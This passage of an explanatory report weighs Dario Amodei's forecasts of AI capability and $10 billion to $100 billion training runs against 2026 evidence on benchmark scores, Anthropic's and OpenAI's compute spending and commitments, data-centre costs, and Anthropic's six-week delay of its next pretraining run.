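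### Whether the models became as capable as Amodei expected

Amodei told Tangen that models costing $10 billion or $100 billion would have a good chance of being "better than most humans at most things". By late 2026 the best models were well past most people in some fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Results are more mixed on ordinary paid work, which is a broader test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. A professional is a harder standard than "most humans", since most people could not do these projects. Amodei's description is therefore close to true, and arguably already true, for work done on a computer, although the index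 does not cover physical work. There is still no public evidence that the training run for any of these models cost $10 billion.

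## What companies spend on compute and data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all the chips they use, so the total each company pays for compute is an upper limit on what an undisclosed training run could have cost it.

### Total spending on compute

The main source on Anthropic's spending is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it in October and amended it in November to add third-quarter results.

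| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was 4.3 times what it had been in the same months of 2025. The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took the 2025 figure from press accounts of a draft of Anthropic's filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of 2026, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the figure for the third quarter.

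The latest jump partly reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Because Amodei's forecasts are in dollars, a chip shortage could help them come true by raising prices, even if no one does a larger training run.

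Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Some of this money pays for inference rather than research. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, in addition to its $4.1 billion of R&D compute. R&D was therefore 60% of the $6.8 billion total, which was about 7% below the figure in the draft filing. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

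There is no reliable split of compute spending between research and serving customers for 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on compute for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the company's total was $8.9 billion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

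### The most that one run could have cost

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. A single $10 billion run would have taken 53% of that. If R&D still made up 60% of the total, the run would have left about $1 billion of R&D compute for experiments and all other models.

Anthropic could not have carried out a $100 billion training run by September 2026, because its total compute spending since the start of 2023 was about $30 billion. That estimate assumes that its 2024 compute bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, as media reports suggested.

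These are upper limits, and actual runs probably cost much less. Denain and Wu analysed the spending of three companies, which put between 9.6% and 22.6% of their R&D compute into final training runs. The table below applies those shares to 2026 and assumes that R&D takes 50% to 60% of all compute spending.

| Company and period | All compute | R&D compute | All final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
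| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $9.4 to $11.3 billion | $0.9 to $2.6 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | $25 to $30 billion | $2.4 to $6.8 billion |

The last column covers every model a company trained in the period, so any single training run would have cost less. On these assumptions, neither company did a $10 billion run in 2026. A $1 billion run looks quite likely at OpenAI and possible at Anthropic.

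The assumptions could be wrong because the shares date from 2024 and 2025, two of the three companies are far smaller than Anthropic, and reinforcement learning may since have made final runs a larger part of the budget. OpenAI could also have chosen to concentrate its spending on one run. A $10 billion run would take a fifth of its planned compute spending for 2026, or 33% to 40% of its R&D compute. OpenAI could afford that, but the share would be much larger than the 9.6% it spent on final runs in 2024.

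Google and Meta own most of their chips and use them for many other purposes, so their training costs are harder to estimate from their budgets, but chip counts help. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 100-day run costing $10 billion needs about 2.1 million H100s, which is probably more than any lab had in total. An 8.6-month run would need only 800,000, but that was still nearly half of OpenAI's chips and two-thirds of Anthropic's. So the $10 billion model that Amodei once thought possible for 2025 was barely feasible that year.

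### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts to spend far more than it has spent so far. By November 2026, its purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure, such as chips and data-centre capacity, to be paid for over coming years.

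Readers may have seen much lower totals. Parekh took his from press reports on a draft of the filing, a few days before Anthropic filed publicly. The public filing left the overall sum blank, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) gave totals that cover different parts of the filing.

| Published total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion (Kahn) | Purchases of cloud computing only |
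| $542 to $567 billion (Forlini) | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125 to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion (Parekh) | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of leases on Google's TPU chips, and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation |
| $895.4 billion (Rijo) | All purchase commitments and leases signed by early November, including leases that have not begun |
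| $900.9 billion (EconoTimes) | A comparable total from the amendment of 10 November |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the October total at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives three figures that add up to nearly the same amount: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of agreements signed or amended later. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so adding them can count some money twice.

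These totals cover much more than training a model. The contracts run for up to 20 years, and Anthropic expects to incur only about half the costs, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030. Many of the chips will run models for customers rather than train them. Some of the money is for power and buildings, including some agreements that last the full 20 years, and Anthropic must also cover the fuel costs of gas-fired generators at some planned sites.

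The payments due soonest are more useful for testing the forecasts. Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, roughly three times what it spent on compute in the previous 12. Under the same assumptions as before, $3.4 billion to $9.6 billion of that would go to final training runs, so Anthropic could do a $10 billion run in that period only by giving final runs a larger share of its compute budget. A $100 billion run would cost more than all the payments due in that year.

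### Why Amodei would not buy more

In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" within one or two years. He said Anthropic did not buy compute faster because he was much less sure how soon those systems would earn trillions of dollars (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

A company has to reserve a data centre one to two years before using it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was then running at about $10 billion a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion, so in theory Anthropic could order nearly $1 trillion a year of compute for late 2027. But Amodei said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring in $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. He said the company would also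 go bankrupt if he were "just off by a year in that rate of growth".

Amodei preferred to risk having too little compute to serve all of Anthropic's customers. He had told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Critics thought this was too cautious. taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. This was partly right. Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past, and in the third quarter it paid high prices for short-term capacity. By the end of October its annualised revenue had reached an estimated $80 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, so growth for the year was close to tenfold.

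But growth had slowed by then. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, which compounds to about 4.7-fold a year. That is slightly below the fivefold growth in Amodei's example, where an order of $1 trillion a year would have ruined the company. The extra cost of short-term compute was painful, but much smaller than the loss he was trying to avoid.

Amodei's reasoning also helps explain why training costs might rise more slowly than he forecast. The case for a $100 billion run rested largely on better models being worth more than they cost. A company can believe that and still limit its spending, because it has to sign contracts before it knows when customers will pay.

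### Data centres and the $100 billion cluster

Amodei's forecast for 2027 was about clusters, and companies spend far more on building those than on any training run. The largest cloud companies expected capital expenditure of nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. These budgets cover many sites and uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

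The largest individual sites are much cheaper than $100 billion.

| Site | Power | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | About 1.1 gigawatts | $35 billion |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX, which now owns xAI) | 946 megawatts of computing equipment | $36 billion |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | About 1.2 gigawatts planned | $36 to $46 billion |

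The costs of Colossus 2 and Abilene are calculated from their power, using Epoch AI's prices of $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment and about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site. Abilene's cost is a range because its 1.2 gigawatts could refer to either the computing equipment or the whole site.

When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres across the United States. The name also refers to a single site, so the figure is easy to mistake for the cost of one cluster.

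Loans for Anthropic's expansion give a rough check on the price per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of TPU systems, and $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. The chips and buildings together cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, somewhat more than the $38 billion used above. At these two prices, a $100 billion cluster would need 2.2 to 2.6 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice as much as Colossus 2 has.

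No operating site appears to have reached that size by late 2026, though some sites under construction could later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that the company's Hyperion site in Louisiana could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years, which would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Meta could still scale back that plan. A $100 billion site under construction in 2027 would satisfy a loose reading of Amodei's forecast, but not one that requires the cluster to be running.

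Across all its data centres, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, worth roughly $57 billion to $72 billion. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be worth $150 billion to $230 billion. If those forecasts are right, each company would have the use of more than $100 billion of computing infrastructure a year before Amodei's date. Most of it is spread over separate sites and serves customers as well as research. Companies can link distant sites for one training run, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, so it is not always clear what counts as one cluster.

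### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. He had told Patel in 2023 that safety concerns might slow the growth in spending.

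The delay is too short to rule out a record-breaking run in 2027. If pretraining starts in mid-January, a 100-day run would end in late April and an 8.6-month run in early October. The longer run would finish in 2028 only if Anthropic started it after about mid-April.

Delaying its largest training run doesn't stop anyone from building clusters, and it saves Anthropic little money. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts are noncancelable, so it must pay for the capacity whether or not it trains a model. In the meantime, it can use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, and its total compute spending can keep rising.
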